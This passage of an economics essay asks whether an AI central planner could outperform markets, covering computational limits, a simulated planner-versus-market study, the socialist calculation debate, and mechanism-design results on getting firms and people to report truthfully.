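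With choices like these, the planner may have to compare whole combinations. If it has 300 possible factory sites and can build on each or leave it empty, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows a method that solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists. If they are right, a superintelligence could not find one either. Shalizi adds that quantum computers would not remove this difficulty in general.

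The worst cases may be rare, however. Every day, grid operators make thousands of yes-or-no decisions about which power stations to start. They stop searching once the software has proved that no other schedule could be more than slightly cheaper. Tolerating a small error barely speeds up an ordinary linear programme, but here it can let the software finish overnight when it would otherwise never finish.

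Samothrakis dealt with economies of scale by letting the recipes change with output. Each factory would report the inputs it needs at different levels of output, such as how much milk it needs for one pound of cheese, for two pounds, and so on. The computer would then solve Leontief's equation repeatedly until the recipes matched the outputs. He can guarantee the right answer only if the curves relating inputs to output are well behaved, which large fixed costs tend to prevent. The method also doesn't choose between plans.

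Uncertainty also enlarges the problem. Ten events that might or might not happen during a year, such as a drought or a strike, give 1,024 possible combinations, and forty give about a trillion. A complete plan would contain a response to each combination. Samothrakis proposed reducing the computation by planning the year as though the forecast were correct, carrying out one day of the plan, and calculating a new one overnight.

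Frequent replanning works less well for decisions that are hard to undo, such as building a dam, and it cannot make up for a lack of reserves. In one of Samothrakis's simulations, a village divided its output between consumption and investment while part of its stock vanished at random. When it invested too little, it collapsed and never recovered.

Markets cannot avoid these difficulties either. Economists often judge a market by its equilibrium, a set of prices at which people want to buy exactly what others want to sell. Computer scientists have proved that, for some standard descriptions of what people want, finding such prices is as hard as solving a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method. Having millions of people calculate at once may not be enough, because doubling the number of traders only doubles the computing power, while the difficulty of the worst cases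 can grow exponentially. The theorems showing that markets are efficient also fail when there are fixed costs, which Shalizi expects to produce monopolies.

No real market is likely to reach the textbook optimum, so a planner would only have to come closer to it than the market people would otherwise have.

The market may still be the faster approximation. Shalizi cites a result by Rob Axtell, who simulates economies person by person. If people trade in pairs, they come close to an equilibrium in time that grows as the square of the number of goods. An economy with a thousand times as many goods would then take a million times as long, rather than 30 billion times. The drawback is that the final prices depend on who happened to trade with whom.

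An AI planner could use the same shortcut by dividing the economy among many smaller planners, each responsible for an industry or a region, and having them trade steel and electricity with each other at shadow prices. Shalizi observed that each smaller planner would then be much like a firm, and that their failures to coordinate would be much like the "anarchy of the market" that socialists hoped to abolish. Unlike ordinary firms, however, the smaller planners could all share one owner and one aim.

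### A planner against two simulated markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two markets in the same simulated economies, each with 150 sectors, 140 firms and ten regions. The planner received a slightly inaccurate estimate of demand, solved Leontief's equation and gave priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms adjusted their output and prices over ten rounds. The augmented market had smoother prices and larger reserves of goods against shortages.

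A separate part of the program scored the results on eleven kinds of harm, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution. It combined these scores into a welfare loss, using 25 sets of weights.

| | Planner | Market | Augmented market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss in ten main worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Mean loss in five further worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Essential demand unmet in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

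The planner beat the augmented market in every world under every set of weights. Fernández Salguero also searched by computer for combinations of cyberattacks, corruption and other troubles that would make the planner do worse than the market, and found none. The planner's lead was narrowest in a shortage of capacity, where its loss reached 96% of the augmented market's under the least favourable weights.

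He does not conclude that planning is better, because his own design favoured the planner. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, and in a representative world 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm. No firm could enter an empty sector, however high the price rose, whereas the planner set a target for every sector. Informal suppliers and emergency stocks still provided some goods in the empty sectors, but the market lacked its main way of responding to a shortage.

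The scoring also helped the planner. The program scored unmet demand for essential goods, and the planner's rules raised the supply of those goods towards 94% of demand. The markets had no such rule, though a real government can hold reserves or ration fuel without planning everything else. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights to a constant zero, so no test could have shown it mistreating anyone.

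The program also failed to subtract what industry would use up when it compared the planner's total output with what final users wanted. In the steel example, it would have counted all 120 units as available to households, when they could have only 60. Another simplification favored the simulated firms instead, because they could produce without buying any inputs.

Running the simulation again could not correct any of this, because every run used the same rules. Fernández Salguero tried 100 more worlds, and the planner won in all of them. Computing speed did not limit the planner, since solving a larger version of Leontief's equation, with 2,600 sectors, took eight thousandths of a second. For a fairer contest, he proposes making firms and planners buy the same inputs, letting firms enter empty sectors, and making the planner pay for new factories and wait while workers build them. He expects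 the planner would then win less often.

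## Could it obtain the knowledge that markets use?

In Fernández Salguero's simulation, the planner received an estimate of what everyone wanted from the program. A real planner would have to find that out, and would also have to learn what production requires, such as how much energy a district's factories need to make a pump. AI has reopened the socialist calculation debate, in which economists argued from 1920 until the 1940s over whether a central authority could ever learn such things.

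### Mises, Lange and Hayek

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises accepted that a socialist state could keep money and let people trade consumer goods. If people swap one cigar for five cigarettes, officials can see what each is worth to smokers. But the state would own every mine, machine and railway, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices.

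Mises asked how such a state would decide whether to build a railway. The line would save resources when transporting some goods, but building it would use up iron, coal, machinery and labour. In a market, a company can express all of these in money and compare them. The state could order engineers to build the line anyway, but Mises thought it would rely on "vague estimates", because it had no common unit for comparing the savings with the resources used.

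He came close to a way round the problem when he granted that a planner might value a machine by working out how much worse off people would be without it. That value is nearly a shadow price, but he denied that the planner could convert it into anything like a money price. Linear programming does make that conversion. In the example of the pumps and heaters, labour and energy each had a shadow price of 1, in the same units as the value of a pump. A planner can therefore compare iron with labour without a market in either, provided it already knows the recipes and what each final product is worth.

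Mises had a stronger argument about change. He accepted that an unchanging economy could keep using the arrangements the market had left behind. In a real economy, those arrangements would become outdated, and he thought the state would have no way to work out new ones.

Oskar Lange argued in 1936 and 1937 that a planning board could find suitable prices by trial and error. The state would own the major industries, and the board would set the prices of the things that factories buy from one another. Managers would be told to use the cheapest methods and to expand output until the last unit cost as much to make as it sold for. Lange later wrote that the board could start from arbitrary prices, then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus.

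Suppose the board prices tin at £20 a kilo. Factories order 120 tonnes and the mines offer 80, so the board tries £25. Factories then order 110 tonnes and the mines offer 90. At £30 both figures are 100, so the board leaves the price alone. It has found the right price without learning what anybody does with tin. Lange was so pleased with this answer that he proposed putting a statue of Mises in the planning board's hall, to thank him for raising the problem. However, Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* notes that Lange's views on whether socialism was feasible changed back and forth throughout his life.

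Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought the whole discussion had wrongly started by assuming that somebody has all the relevant facts. If somebody did, he wrote, the problem of finding the best use of resources would be "purely one of logic". A committee of experts might hold most of a society's scientific knowledge, but it would not know that a particular machine is standing idle this week or that a steamer is about to leave port half empty. Almost everyone has some knowledge of this kind that few others share.

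Hayek gave two reasons why a central board could not simply collect them. First, economic problems arise from change, and by the time the board has heard about a change, weighed it and sent out an order, it may be too late to act. Second, statistics lump together things that differ in quality and location, and those differences can determine whether a particular builder can use a particular stock of tiles. So the "man on the spot" has to decide. He needs only some indication from the rest of the economy of how scarce things have become, and a price gives him that, as it did for the coffee drinkers who had never heard of the frost.

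Lange's board would also use prices, so this does not refute him outright, but it casts doubt on how quickly the board could set them and how specific they could be. Officials who revise the price of roof tiles once a month could not price a single damaged consignment in a harbour the same afternoon, though two traders could agree on a price in a few minutes.

Hayek also conceded, importantly for AI, that it is "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the scattered information to reach the market's solution. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that neither Mises nor Hayek explained clearly enough why planning should be impossible in principle, and looks to entrepreneurs for an explanation.

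### Scattered, tacit or not yet discovered

In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek to argue that a lack of intelligence is not why central planning fails. It wrote that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and that a centralised AI would have the same trouble gathering it. DBx (2026), a free-market blogger who quoted the passage, added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. But a planner would overcome some of these obstacles far more easily than others.

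Much of the knowledge that Hayek described is hard to collect only because it is scattered among many people. A warehouse keeper who has forty spare pallets of tiles could tell anyone who asked. A ministry in 1945 could not ask every warehouse keeper every morning, and even if it had, it would have had to condense the replies into averages. An AI planner could hold all those conversations at once and keep a separate record for each pallet. Hayek's point about statistics therefore depends mostly on how little a human office can read. This does not settle whether the keepers would tell the planner the truth.

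Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words, like that of Asimov's cotton buyers. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". The Adam Smith Institute's *Does AI make central planning work?* gives the example of producers who understand their local market but could not write down how, and concludes that nobody can transmit such knowledge to a central planner. This doesn't follow, because people can pass on skills they cannot explain. Apprentices have always learned such skills by watching and trying, and machines can now learn in much the same way. Polanyi was right that no schooling in the theory of the motor car could replace a driver's skill, but driverless cars learned to drive largely from examples.

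Some knowledge does not exist yet. Nobody knows whether a street would support a second bakery until somebody opens one, so a planner that had collected everything people know still would not have the answer. Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as making this claim too, since in Hayek's account markets produce new signals as well as process old ones. Better sensors and longer conversations would not help, because the planner would have to open the bakery to find out.

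### What changes when headquarters can copy local knowledge

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) presents a mathematical model of who should own a business's assets when scattered and tacit knowledge becomes easy to copy. One of its examples is a chain of cafés with a headquarters and two local managers.

Each café manager can put effort into things that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. She and headquarters later bargain over the proceeds, and her share depends partly on what she could earn if the talks broke down. If she owns the premises and the ovens, she could keep baking without the chain, so she would benefit from her effort with or without a deal. If headquarters owns them, she would be left with nothing if the talks failed, so she has less reason to make the effort. The advantage of central ownership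 is that headquarters can coordinate the cafés' decisions.

In the first case, only the manager can hold the local knowledge, and an oven is worthless to headquarters without it. Taking over the ovens therefore reduces the managers' incentive to invest without increasing headquarters' own. In the model, local ownership then always produces more than central ownership. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

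Now suppose that AI can copy the knowledge. Headquarters can own the oven together with the know-how that makes it useful, and can collect the gains from coordination. But it may not be able to keep track of every café at once. With many managers, central ownership produces more if

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

- N is the number of local managers, each with one bundle of assets (here, a café and the knowledge needed to run it).
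- K is the number of those bundles that headquarters can process in time to coordinate them. It cannot be larger than N.
- λ is the gain from coordination. If λ is 2, a little extra effort produces twice as much when headquarters directs a café jointly with others as when it directs that café alone. If λ is 1, there is no gain.
- α measures local autonomy, from 0 to 1. It is the share of the return on extra effort that a manager could get without headquarters.

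The condition comes from adding up the managers' incentives to make an effort. In the bargaining, what a manager can produce together with headquarters has a weight of w = (N−1)/(2(N+1)), and what she can produce alone has a weight of one half. Under central ownership she can produce nothing alone and only K cafés benefit from coordination, so the total incentive is proportional to Kwλ. Under local ownership all N managers contribute to the total, which is N(w + α/2). Central ownership gives the stronger incentive when Kwλ is larger than N(w + α/2), and dividing both sides by Kw gives the formula. The derivation assumes that the managers are identical.

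With 100 cafés and α = 0.5, a headquarters that can process only ten of them would need λ, the factor by which coordination multiplies the productivity of effort, to exceed about 15.1. That is hard to believe for cafés. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.5.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If λ were 1.4 in this example, central ownership might still produce more than having the managers own the cafés, for instance because headquarters' efforts matter much more than the managers' efforts.

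More computing power can only lower the threshold so far. When N is very large, (N+1)/(N−1) is almost 1, so even if headquarters can process everything, λ must still be above roughly 1 + α to meet the condition. It is easy to imagine λ being that high for power stations on one grid, where a mistake at one can black out the others, but much harder for hairdressers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ for an economy, and they acknowledge that using one value for every combination of assets is a strong assumption. In their model, headquarters also has to bargain with its managers over the proceeds, which an AI planner with authority over a whole society might not have to do.

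### Cookies, supermarkets and borrowed prices

Some firms centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system that gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The instructions were based on forecasts of customer numbers. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan and "not to plan".

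Walmart did something similar on a far larger scale. From 1987 it linked its stores by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where staff could see sales of each item as they happened. By 1991 its software generated restocking orders for individual stores and shared the data with suppliers. Headquarters staff, not store managers, decided what each store would sell and in what quantity. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think Walmart's data can now give the executive the advantage.

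Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point out that large chains have taken over much of American retailing. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. This is weaker evidence, because a big company can leave many decisions to its branches, and chains may grow for reasons that have little to do with information, such as buying more cheaply in bulk. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say only that these trends are consistent with their theory, and that the trends need not predict what more powerful AI will do.

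In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that Mises and Hayek were wrong about planning because Walmart already does it. In a passage quoted by Econlib, they say the company plans millions of products using plenty of information other than prices, and that this "works incredibly well".

The usual reply is that Walmart plans in an economy with market prices. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can’t Calculate* illustrates this with the American supermarket chain Publix. Its managers can look up what collard greens and ham hocks cost, estimate whether they could sell them at a profit, and later check whether they were right. Mises had made the same point about the state-owned companies of his day, which he called an "oasis" of socialism in a society that still used market prices. They could keep proper accounts because they bought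 their supplies in markets, and they knew which improvements to adopt because they could see private firms adopting them.

This reply seems right that Walmart's success does not show the company would know what to do without market prices. When it chooses between two ways of moving freight, it compares wages, diesel prices and haulage rates that it did not set. But Walmart does show that detailed local facts about a vast range of goods can reach a headquarters quickly enough to be useful, which Hayek doubted.

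How much the reply weakens the case for an AI planner depends on the kind of planner. Pigovian Max would keep market prices and only adjust them, so it could use them as Walmart does. Quantity Max would have to compute shadow prices for everything from crude oil to machine tools. It could start from the last market prices, so its first years would probably be its easiest and a poor test of how it would do later.

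### The argument of 2026

In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, the European economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, wrote that a planned economy "was never remotely realistic — until now" (quoted in INDEP, *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate*, 2026). He suggested that AI might do better than prices by directly predicting what people want and what it would cost to produce.

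Craig Pirrong, a finance professor, answered him in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, on the site Streetwise Professor. He wrote that a retailer's data might predict which car someone will buy, but not how much leisure that person would give up for more goods. That preference is private and may change from day to day. Production changes too, he argued, as machines break and workers discover better ways to use them. He described an AI as "bound by history" because it learns from past data.

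A system connected to the factory could learn that a machine has broken as soon as the foreman does, unlike a model that finished its training last year and has had no news since. If robots do the work, whatever one of them learns on the job can be copied to the rest. The planner could also offer people different working hours at different rates of pay and see what they choose, so it would not have to predict how much leisure they want.

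Pirrong's best argument is that an AI planner would eliminate the transactions it needs to learn from. Sandbu had suggested that AI could collect prices from huge numbers of transactions, but Pirrong replied that if the AI allocates the resources itself, "those transactions will never occur". A planner that let people spend a budget in shops would still learn how much they value finished goods, but it would lose the prices firms now pay each other for steel, land and machine tools, which are the prices Mises was worried about.

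Electricity markets suggest a partial solution. Pirrong himself observes that American grid operators work somewhat like Lange's board. Power stations submit offers and buyers submit bids for each location, sometimes for periods as short as five minutes, and a central program calculates which stations should run. The calculation is centralised, but the operator does not need to discover what each turbine costs to run, because the owners put a figure in their offers. An AI planner could use the same method for steel or land if it left some participants independent enough to make serious bids.

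A 2026 preprint, *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, makes a related argument about foundation models, which are large AI models trained on very broad data. It holds that these models compress patterns from economies that markets coordinated, so their economic knowledge is second-hand and they lack information about opportunity costs. The opportunity cost of using a plot of land for a clinic, for example, is the value of the land's best alternative use. According to the preprint, only competitive bidding reveals what such alternatives are worth.

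A planner could compute opportunity costs, known as shadow prices, from its own figures, but these would not account for any use that nobody had told it about. In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling makes a more careful version of the claim, that machines cannot discover opportunity costs "without humans in the loop". Her version allows for a planner that asks people what they would do with the land, or auctions it.

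The preprint also reports that, among 127 AI companies studied between 2022 and 2024, dependence on one supplier of models and how often a company changed its business plan helped to predict which companies survived. This tells us little about economic planning, because all 127 companies operated in a market.

Its more general claim, that such models cannot produce knowledge that is really new, looks doubtful now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, because a computer can verify a proof. Judging a new snack requires asking people whether they like it.

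The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* defends human judgement with the example of a bank manager. A local business owner asks her for more time to repay a loan, and she senses that something is wrong. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings, but she perceives these cues all at once and could not list them. The essay admits that a model trained on video might learn the same cues, as driverless cars learned to recognise cues on the road. But it argues that lending is different in kind, because the manager interprets the man's behaviour through years of living in the town, and because her own reputation depends on the decision.

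It also objects that somebody has to choose what goes into the training data. If the bank records the conversation and the outcome of the loan but leaves out the handshake, the bank's view of what matters shapes what the model learns.

These are good reasons to expect a crude system to lend badly, but they are less convincing against one that can hold the conversation itself, ask its own questions and find out years later which borrowers repaid. It would need to predict at least as accurately as the manager whether the man will repay, but not to perceive him as she does. A bank could test this by comparing the system's decisions with hers. Training might also serve the same purpose in a machine as the manager's fear for her reputation. But no record of past loans can settle how much weight a loyal customer's hardship should have against the bank's losses.

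### What no planner could know in advance

The Cosmos Institute is more persuasive about discovery. Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 over the objections of the rest of the company, whose surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and guessed they would want something smaller. According to the essay, even far better surveys would not have led Sony to the idea, since people wanted a Walkman partly because it existed.

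Nothing in this story requires the inventor to be human. Morita started from something he had seen, and an AI that watched people struggle with heavy stereos might have had the same idea. It could then have made a few thousand players and put them in shops. Suresh Naidu, in *The Evidence-based Policy Path to Socialism*, argues that detailed records of transactions and AI models of human behaviour have changed the old debate, and hopes for a society that can "self-experiment transparently". A planner might run better trials than companies do. It could offer a product in forty towns chosen at random, compare them with forty others and publish the results, which a company would keep secret.

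A superintelligent planner would still have to run the trials, because people often don't know what they will choose until they have the choice, and using a product can change what they want next. It could not discover a preference that nobody has formed yet, although it might guess better than Morita's colleagues did. Companies face the same limit, but a planner with no rivals may never learn what it failed to offer. If it had decided against portable music, its records would have shown a population content with large stereos. In a market, another company could have noticed the gap and made money from it.

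The economist Israel Kirzner called the ability to notice such gaps alertness. In his story, retold in a Cosmos Institute essay, a mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her crying child, then sees that it is only marbles in a plastic container. She already had marbles and a container in her kitchen but had never thought to combine them. The essay concludes that alertness is hard to program because it is not inference from known facts. But a machine that could consider every combination of objects in a kitchen might be much more alert than a tired parent, so a lack of alertness looks more like a human limitation than one that every planner would share.

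*AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a reply to Sandbu from the Dutch pension investor APG, grants that AI can experiment too, but asks who would decide which ideas to test, which projects get more money and which failures deserve a second chance. In a market, millions of companies, investors and customers make those decisions separately. Consumers were not asking for an iPhone in 2006, but Apple could develop one without first convincing a central authority that they would want it.

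Separate decisions are valuable because people make different mistakes. Suppose a new product is worth making, and any one judge has a 20% chance of recognizing this. If ten judges make unrelated mistakes, the chance that at least one of them will back it is 89%. If the judges are ten copies of the same AI and always reach the same verdict, the chance is still 20%. A cleverer AI would have a better chance than 20%, but consulting copies of itself would not improve that chance.

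The Soviet Union may have suffered from having a single judge. Writing for the IMF (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey compares Silicon Valley with Zelenograd, the computing centre that the Soviet government built on the edge of Moscow. In California, inventors moved between start-ups that were running many experiments at once. Officials in Moscow controlled all the innovation in Zelenograd, which failed although the country had plenty of scientific talent. The two places differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the failure came from having a single judge.

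A planner could imitate the independence found in markets. Developers already make learning systems try options that look inferior, in case they turn out well. Similarly, a planner could give budgets to many AIs with different training and let each back its own ideas. It could also let people start businesses. But the AIs would have to be free to spend money on things the planner thought were mistakes, and the planner would have to resist cutting them off too early. Independence wastes a lot of money in markets, since most new ventures fail and rivals often repeat each other's work, and a planner would be tempted to save that money.

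Distance also limits every planner, though less severely. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel through optical fibre to the other side of the world. That delay doesn't affect how much bread a town should bake, but combat drones and the equipment that protects power lines from faults have to react faster. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect some decisions to stay local even if machines make all of them. They add that nobody can write instructions for every contingency, so local machines may need some authority.

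This supports Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the "man on the spot", but a machine belonging to the planner could make those decisions. A controller at a substation can act at once on what it senses and still serve the same aim as the system that runs the grid. It would need information about scarcity elsewhere, which the planner could send as shadow prices. Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the facts would have to use something like them. His argument about speed is therefore a stronger argument for local decisions than for private ownership.

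Independent trials would also help people judge the planner itself. The Cosmos Institute points out that an entrepreneur who guesses wrong loses her own money, while a society that dismantles its price system cannot reverse the decision. That may be too strong, since the former Soviet countries did bring markets back, though with great hardship. But if one AI ran the whole world's economy, nobody could see how a different planner, or a market, would have handled the same year. Mises's state-owned companies could at least copy the private firms around them. Fresco's plan to begin with a single experimental city would preserve that comparison for a while, and so would having several planners in different countries, as long as people could see the results and move from one system to another.

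## Would people and firms tell it the truth?

A warehouse keeper with forty spare pallets of tiles may tell the planner she has ten if she expects the planner to take them and thinks she will need them in the spring. Private information is what a person or firm knows about its own wants or costs and can misreport. This differs from the problem of tacit knowledge, because the keeper knows exactly how many pallets she has and could easily say so.

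Lange's planning board would have had this problem too. If a few large factories had ordered less tin than they wanted while the board was still adjusting the price, the price would have stopped below £30 and they would have paid less for every kilo. William Vickrey described a state marketing agency in this position in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). He thought the agency might resist such tactics in a static economy, but would find that much harder if the right price kept changing. The danger is greatest when there are few traders, since one buyer among thousands can hardly move the price.

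### Targets that punish good work

Soviet factory managers earned a bonus if they met the annual output target. The encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect* puts the bonus at 40 to 60 per cent of a monthly salary, with more for beating the target. But planners set the next target by "planning from the achieved level", so a factory that did well got a harder one, which is known as the ratchet effect.

Suppose a factory has a target of 100 tonnes and could make 120. If the manager makes 120, she gets a large bonus this year, but her target next year will be so high that she will miss it if one furnace breaks. If she makes 102, she can collect a smaller bonus for years. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models this choice between a reward now and harder targets later.

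Soviet reformers tried to get more ambitious plans out of managers by basing their bonuses on both the target and whether the factory met it. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Weitzman 1976) analyses this scheme. In a made-up example, the planners propose 100 tonnes and the manager may raise the target. She earns 5 roubles for each tonne she adds to the target and 3 for each tonne she makes beyond it, and loses 7 for each tonne she falls short. If she expects to make 110 tonnes, promising 110 earns her 50 roubles. Promising 100 earns her 30, and so does promising 120, because she gains 100 for the higher target but loses 70 for missing it. An honest target therefore earns her the most this year, but the planners will start from 110 next year, which will make her next bonus harder to earn.

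Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, traced the problem to the planner's freedom to revise rewards. In their model, only the firm knows whether it is productive. The planner sets a reward for the first year, sees the output and then sets a new reward for the second. A productive firm may therefore imitate an unproductive one in the first year to get better terms later. To prevent this, the planner may have to offer a first-year scheme that it would reject if only that year mattered.

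Economists have disagreed about how strong the ratchet was. David Granick argued in 1980 that the statistics did not show Soviet planners raising targets after good results. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* defends the usual view that they did, partly with East German data in which officials adjusted targets in response to performance. A more recent study, *The Ratchet Effect*, used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Targets rose after good results, but the managers who had done well found their next targets easier. So a rising target is harmless if the manager's ability to meet it rises by more.

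An AI planner might be able to commit to a rule for setting targets in a way that a ministry could not, because its designers could publish the rule and make it impossible to change for ten years. But the planner would then have to keep using targets it knew were too low, even when higher ones would clearly benefit everybody else.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a related problem he called the soft budget constraint. An ordinary firm that keeps spending more than it earns goes bankrupt. A firm with a soft budget constraint expects the state to cover its losses, so it has little reason to keep costs down or to report them honestly when it asks for money.

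The planner's benevolence could give firms more reason to lie. Suppose a steelworks would be worth 100, and its managers say it will cost 60 to build although they know it will cost 130. Once the planner has spent 60, finishing the works will cost another 70. A benevolent planner would finish it, because the remaining 70 buys something worth 100, even though the project as a whole loses 30. Managers who expect this have an incentive to submit the low estimate. To prevent this, the planner has to catch the lie at the start, punish the managers personally, or be willing to abandon a half-built steelworks.

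### A charge that makes honesty pay

Heller's *Introduction to mechanism design* (2026) describes the field as "reverse game theory". Economists choose the outcome they want and look for rules under which self-interested people will produce it, instead of asking how people will behave under given rules.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe live by a river, and a footbridge would cost £12,000, split equally between them. The planner asks each of them what the bridge is worth to them and builds it if the answers add up to at least £12,000. It then works out what it would have done without each person's answer. Anyone whose answer changed the decision pays an extra charge equal to the net loss this caused the others.

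| | Value of the bridge | Share of the cost | Net value | Net value to the other two | Extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Chloe | 3 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The net values add up to 2, so the planner builds the bridge. Without Ana, the total would have been −1 and the planner would not have built it, so she pays a charge of 1. The planner would still have built it without Ben or without Chloe.

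Ana pays 5 in all for a bridge worth 7 to her. She cannot reduce that by lying, because her charge depends only on what Ben and Chloe say. If she claims 5 or more, she gets the bridge and still pays 5. If she claims less, there is no bridge and she loses her gain of 2. Exaggerating would not help her even if the bridge were worth only 4.5 to her, because she would then pay 5 for it. Chloe could stop the bridge by claiming that it is worth nothing to her, but she would pay 3 for changing the decision and avoid a loss of only 1.

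The economist Edward Clarke proposed this kind of charge in 1971, and Tideman and Tullock (1976) explained it in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*. Refunding the money can give people a reason to lie. Suppose the planner splits Ana's charge of 1 equally among the three neighbours, so that Ben gets a third. If Ben now claims that the bridge is worth only 2 to him, the answers still add up to 12 and the planner still builds it. But Ana's charge rises to 3, so Ben's refund triples to 1.

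Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2008) note in *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems* that no rule for deciding on a public project can always make honesty each person's best choice and also balance the budget exactly. The planner could give any surplus to people in another town. Tideman and Tullock thought that refunding it to the voters would do little harm if there were more than about a hundred of them, since one vote would then rarely change the outcome.

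In *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, Guo (2026) proved that a planner can return almost all of the money it collects from a very large group without giving anyone a reason to lie. The planner must calculate each person's payment without using that person's own report to estimate the total. Guo's method estimates the total from other people's reports, then estimates the resulting error, then the error in that estimate, and so on. The best earlier guarantee for all possible valuations approached only half of the achievable benefit. However, Guo's bound on the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/log log n, where n is the number of people. Even for eight billion people, log log n is only about 3, so the guarantee may be weak for any real population.

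Clarke's charge has other weaknesses. If two of the neighbours each claimed that the bridge was worth 100, the planner would build it and neither would pay a charge, because either claim would have been enough without the other. AI assistants negotiating for their owners could easily arrange this. Tideman and Tullock worried that voters would not bother to study the options, but an assistant could do that for them. Pivato (2011), in *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods*, objects that the charge gives wealthier voters disproportionate influence. A planner that evened out incomes would reduce this problem.

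### Trades that people can refuse

Chloe has to pay 4 for a bridge worth 3 to her. If the planner compensated her, she would have a reason to exaggerate her loss. Giving people a reason to be honest is even harder when everyone can refuse to take part.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied one seller and one buyer of a single object. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. Their values are independent, and the possible ranges overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining rules can guarantee that a sale happens exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does, if both sides must expect not to lose by taking part and nobody else puts in money.

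In the standard case, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If every worthwhile sale happened, the average gain would be 1/6, counting pairs who should not trade as zero. The best rule that needs no outside subsidy allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, or about 84% of 1/6. Both averages are integrals of d(1 − d), where d is the buyer's value minus the seller's, taken from 0 to 1 for the first and from 1/4 to 1 for the second.

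In a simple game that achieves this, the buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose values range up to £1,000, and a used lathe is worth £500 to its owner and £700 to a buyer. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, the owner asks for about £583 and the buyer offers £550, so they don't trade, although a sale would have given them a combined gain of £200.

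An outside subsidy removes the obstacle. The planner could charge the buyer whatever the seller says the lathe is worth, and pay the seller whatever the buyer says it is worth. Each would then receive the whole gain from the trade, so neither could do better by lying. The planner would have to add 1/6 per pair on average, or about £167 in this example, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that a smaller subsidy would not be enough. The subsidy goes to the traders, but raising it through taxes does some damage. Vickrey doubted that a similar scheme for a whole market would ever be worth the cost, and noticed that it would also reward firms for merging.

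This theorem is therefore a poor argument for markets over planners, because two traders in a market face the same obstacle and usually nobody subsidizes them. A planner could subsidize the trade or order the sale.

Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, lists some other ways around the obstacle. Auctions with many buyers and sellers come close to full efficiency, so steel and fuel should cause less trouble than a one-off machine. Shared ownership and correlated values can also help. Schottmüller's own result is that buyers and sellers have less to hide if they know their own values only roughly, and the best arrangement he found achieves about 97.5% of the full gain from trade in the standard case. A planner could use this result by limiting what people learn about what they are buying, but few people would consider that benevolent.

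### Choices without money

All these rules use payments. A planner that had abolished money, as Fresco wanted, would need another way to decide whether a town should get a clinic, a school or a library. Suppose 45 people want the clinic most, 40 the school and 15 the library, and the option with the most votes wins. If everyone votes honestly, the town gets the clinic. But if the library's supporters prefer the school to the clinic, they can get the school by voting for it instead of the library.

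Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no voting rule fully escapes this problem. Suppose at least three options can win, people may rank them in any order, and the rule leaves nothing to chance. Then someone can sometimes gain by lying, unless the rule always picks one particular person's favourite.

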